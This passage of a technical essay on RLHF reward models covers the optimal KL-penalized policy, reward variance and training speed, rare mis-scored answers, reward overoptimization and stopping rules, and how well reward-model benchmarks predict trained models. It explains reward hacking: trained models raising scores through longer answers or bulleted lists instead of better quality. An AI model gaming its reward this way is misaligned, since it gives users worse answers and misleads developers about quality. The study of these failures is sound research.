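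π\*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the score, which gives r(y) = β·log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z, and put the result into the objective:

J(π) = β·log Z − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π\*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is the divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. J is therefore highest when π = π\*.

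Taking logarithms gives log π\*(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Training therefore adds the scaled score to log π₀(y), much as A\* adds h to the cost so far. Adding a constant to every score leaves π\* unchanged because the change in log Z cancels it, but other increasing transformations of the scores can change π\*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The starting model produces them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Three reward models rank the answers correctly but space their scores differently. The penalty strength β is 1.

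| | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Best of 4, any of the reward models | 6% | 35% | 59% | 1.53 |
| Training with scores 0, 1, 2 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 1.35 |
| Training with scores 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 46% | 31% | 23% | 0.76 |
| Training with scores 0, 1.9, 2 | 13% | 50% | 37% | 1.25 |

Best-of-4 gives the same result with all three, but training does not. With scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the language model hardly changes. A developer could correct this by lowering β to 0.1, which has the same effect as multiplying the scores by 10. With scores of 0, 1.9 and 2, the trained model gives B most often, even though the reward model ranks C first. No choice of β fully corrects that, because the gaps between the scores have the wrong proportions.

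All three reward models have an accuracy of 100%, but a test of their predicted probabilities could tell them apart. If people prefer B to A 73% of the time, a model that gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.1 predicts only 52%. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that developers may overlook such calibration problems if they look only at benchmark results.

Developers can also discard the spacing between scores. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a reward model judges pairs of answers in a tournament, and each answer's training reward depends only on its final rank. With five distinct ranks, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. However, two almost equal answers can receive rewards as far apart as those of a good answer and a terrible one.

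### Perfect accuracy and slow training

The formula for π\* describes where training would end if it ran to completion. In practice, developers stop much earlier, so the speed of training also matters. Razin and colleagues showed that this speed depends on the reward variance, the variance of the scores across the language model's current answers.

The reason is easiest to see in a model that has one adjustable number for each answer. At the start of training, the push on the number for answer y is

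π(y)·(r(y) − average score)

In the three-answer example, the scores are 0, 1 and 2 and their average is 0.7, so the push on C is 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26. With scores a tenth as large, it is 0.026. The push is also tiny if all the likely answers score about the same and only very rare ones score differently, because π(y) is close to zero for those.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer much higher than all the others. The second proof assumes that the language model has a separate adjustable number for every answer and that training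 uses exact gradients, neither of which is true of real language models.

They therefore tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using the existing reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale, so the differences in variance did not come merely from larger units.

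| | Trained on Pythia's answers | Trained on half of each | Trained on other answers | Squeezed scores | ArmoRM itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's answers | 66% | 64% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on other answers | 63% | 76% | 76% | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with an imperfect reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores. After one pass, the variance of a reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while its accuracy on Pythia's answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

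The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a few reward models and one was built to be accurate but slow to train with. Razin and colleagues also found that with imperfect reward models, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could fall if training continued long enough. High variance isn't sufficient for good training results. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

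Reward variance depends on both the language model and the reward model, so no reward model is best for every language model. Greedy search has no comparable problem, because it picks the state with the lowest estimate, however small the gap between that estimate and the next lowest.

### Rare answers that decide the result

A reward model can also have a very small average error and still lead training to a bad answer. Suppose ordinary answers to a prompt are worth 1 and the reward model scores them correctly, but one answer in 10,000 is worth 0 and gets a score of 2. The average error is 0.0002, and the model misranks only about one random pair of answers in 5,000.

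A program that picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers returns the bad one about 1% of the time, but with 10,000 answers it does so 63% of the time. Penalized training can also go wrong suddenly. The formula for π\* gives the bad answer a probability of 1.5% when β is 0.2 and 69% when β is 0.1.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied the general problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They measured the damage by regret, the gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best possible one. They proved that, for a given distribution of training data that covers every possibility, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. In the example, the reward model would have to overrate the bad answer by at least 1 to score it as high as the ordinary ones, so an average error below 0.0001 would rule this out.

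But they also proved that for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for drifting. A language model can write an enormous number of answers, most with probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, so the error that would guarantee safety is too small to reach in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also cautions that good predictions on the training data don't guarantee good behavior on the answers the optimized model produces.

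### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models to imitate a "gold standard" reward function, then optimized language models against these reward models. The gold-standard score followed a typical pattern, first rising and then falling. The fall was smaller with larger reward models and more training data.

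*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. For a choice among three answers, every policy is a point in a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives one particular answer. The average reward rises at a constant rate in one direction across the triangle. For tasks with many steps, the triangle becomes a many-sided shape with more dimensions, and each point represents how often a policy takes each action in each state.

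They compare two reward functions by the angle between the directions in which the two functions rise fastest. The angle is zero exactly when both put all policies in the same order, which is a stricter condition than putting the answers in the same order. In the earlier example, the scores 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are at an angle of zero to the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but the scores 0, 1.9 and 2 are at an angle of 27°. A policy that gives A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time has a true average of 1.2, compared with 1 for always giving B. Under the scores 0, 1.9 and 2, the order reverses because the mixed policy still averages 1.2 but always giving B averages 1.9.

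A different set of rewards shows how the true reward can rise and then fall.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Score | 0 | 1.8 | 2 |

Suppose training starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C, which gives a true average of 1.17. It always moves in the direction that raises the average score fastest, so it first shifts probability from A to both B and C. When A reaches zero, B is at 47% and C at 53%, and the true average has risen to 1.74. The only way to raise the score further is then to shift probability from B to C. Training ends with C at 100%, and the true average falls to 1.5.

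At the edge, the score also begins to rise much more slowly for the same distance moved, and Karwowski and colleagues use this as a signal to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that might separate the score from the true reward. Training should stop when

gain in score per unit of distance < sin(θ) × the fastest possible gain

where the fastest possible gain is the rate away from any edge. The angle in the example is 19°, and its sine is 0.33. Along the edge the gain is only 9% of the fastest rate, so training stops there, with the true average at 1.74. The rule is cautious, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall. If the scores had been exactly right, stopping at the edge would have lost about 5% of the reward.

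Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The 19.3% depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is in language models. The rule also needs a value for θ, which they suggest estimating from expert judgments. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

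### How well benchmarks predict the trained model

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. Later studies suggest that accuracy often predicts the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of training, as the derivations above lead us to expect.

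In most categories of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. In *ToolRM* (2025), which covers answers that call software tools, the average correlation for best-of-32 was 0.84.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced language models of about equal quality. Malik and colleagues reported results from the best checkpoint in training, which would hide any later decline. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, even if the reward model had one of the highest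 scores. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

The choice of benchmark matters too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained language models with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. Best-of-n results are not always easier to predict than PPO results. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO.

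*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models with almost the same accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Both are language models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Lai and colleagues used each to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

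| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. A reward model correctly ranks the kinder answer higher, but its stated reason is that the answer uses a bulleted list. Training can then teach the language model to write lists rather than be kinder.

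Across the reward models Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained model, while the share of choices that were both correct and well reasoned correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The second range is probably too high as a general estimate, because they compared only a handful of reward models and had trained some of them to give sound reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, also wrote or compiled the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

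*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar problem with answer length. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the score by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept the length much more stable. Reward models with higher benchmark scores did not always produce better models after training.

Accuracy also gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight, as a rank correlation does for states in a search. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some of these errors do no harm in training, and some help. Versions of accuracy that account for this usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation could still be weak.

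### How far the comparison with search goes

Reward models share many of the weaknesses of heuristics, but RLHF changes the language model and therefore its answers, while a search doesn't change the states it chooses among. If the reward model overrates long answers, training makes them more common, and the reward model then scores more answers unlike those it was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the problem gets worse as the language model drifts from the reward model's training data. The penalty limits this drift but doesn't correct the scores.

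We may learn little about new options from a good ranking of existing ones, as an experiment with simulated robots shows. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) used a learned simulator to rank 45 control policies on each of two tasks. Its rankings agreed closely with the actual ones (τ = 0.96 and 0.80). Yet when they optimized policies against the simulator, actual performance fell. Predicted performance did not rise on average either, so the fall cannot be explained simply by the simulator overrating the new behavior.

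The true reward of an answer is also much less certain than h\*. An optimal planner can compute h\* for small tasks, and anyone can check whether a plan reaches the goal, but there is no similar way to find an answer's true reward. As *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, developers usually evaluate a reward model indirectly, by training a language model with it and judging the results. Those results also depend on the training method and its settings. Because developers rely on human approval for both training and evaluation, a flaw in people's judgment can affect both without anyone noticing.

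The experiments of Sun and Razin avoid this difficulty by using another reward model as the ground truth, so 100% accuracy means perfect agreement with that model, not with people. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, which makes the problem more like search. Low reward variance could still slow training there, because the analysis by Razin and colleagues doesn't depend on where the rewards come from.
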